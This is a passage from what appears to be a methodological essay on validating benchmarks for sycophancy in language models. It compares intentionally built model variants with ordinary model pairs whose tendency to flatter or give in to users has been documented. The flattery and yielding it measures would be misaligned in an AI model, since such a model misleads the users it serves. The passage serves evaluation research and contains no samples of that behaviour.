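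The calculation assumes that ordinary training is another method of the same sort, which is the point in doubt. A second safeguard is to repeat the comparison on base models from different developers, since *The Model Organism Lottery* found that changing the base model could reorder the methods. Testing two methods on each of three base models will usually be more informative than testing six methods on one.

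Testing the assumption directly requires pairs of ordinary models that are close in capability and whose behaviour someone has documented without using the benchmark or anything much like it. For example, human reviewers might have rated samples of real conversations with two releases of the same model, or a company's complaint records might show that one release gave in to users far more often. Before running the benchmark, the validator should write down which model in each pair ought to score worse. With five such pairs, a useless benchmark would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right.

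The capability tests and the equivalence margin apply to these pairs too, although ordinary models will seldom match as closely as variants of one model. Where a capability gap remains, the slope from the crossed design estimates how much the gap contributes to the difference in scores.

If the benchmark separates the built variants but orders the ordinary pairs no better than chance, the differences between ordinary models may be too small for it to detect, or its scores may depend on traces of the building process. A graded family can help decide between these explanations. Suppose the benchmark reliably detects a 10-point change in flattery among built variants, and the reviewers found a 20-point difference between two ordinary models on the same measure. If the benchmark gives those two models the same score, the size of the difference can't explain the failure, and the result from the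 built variants has not carried over.
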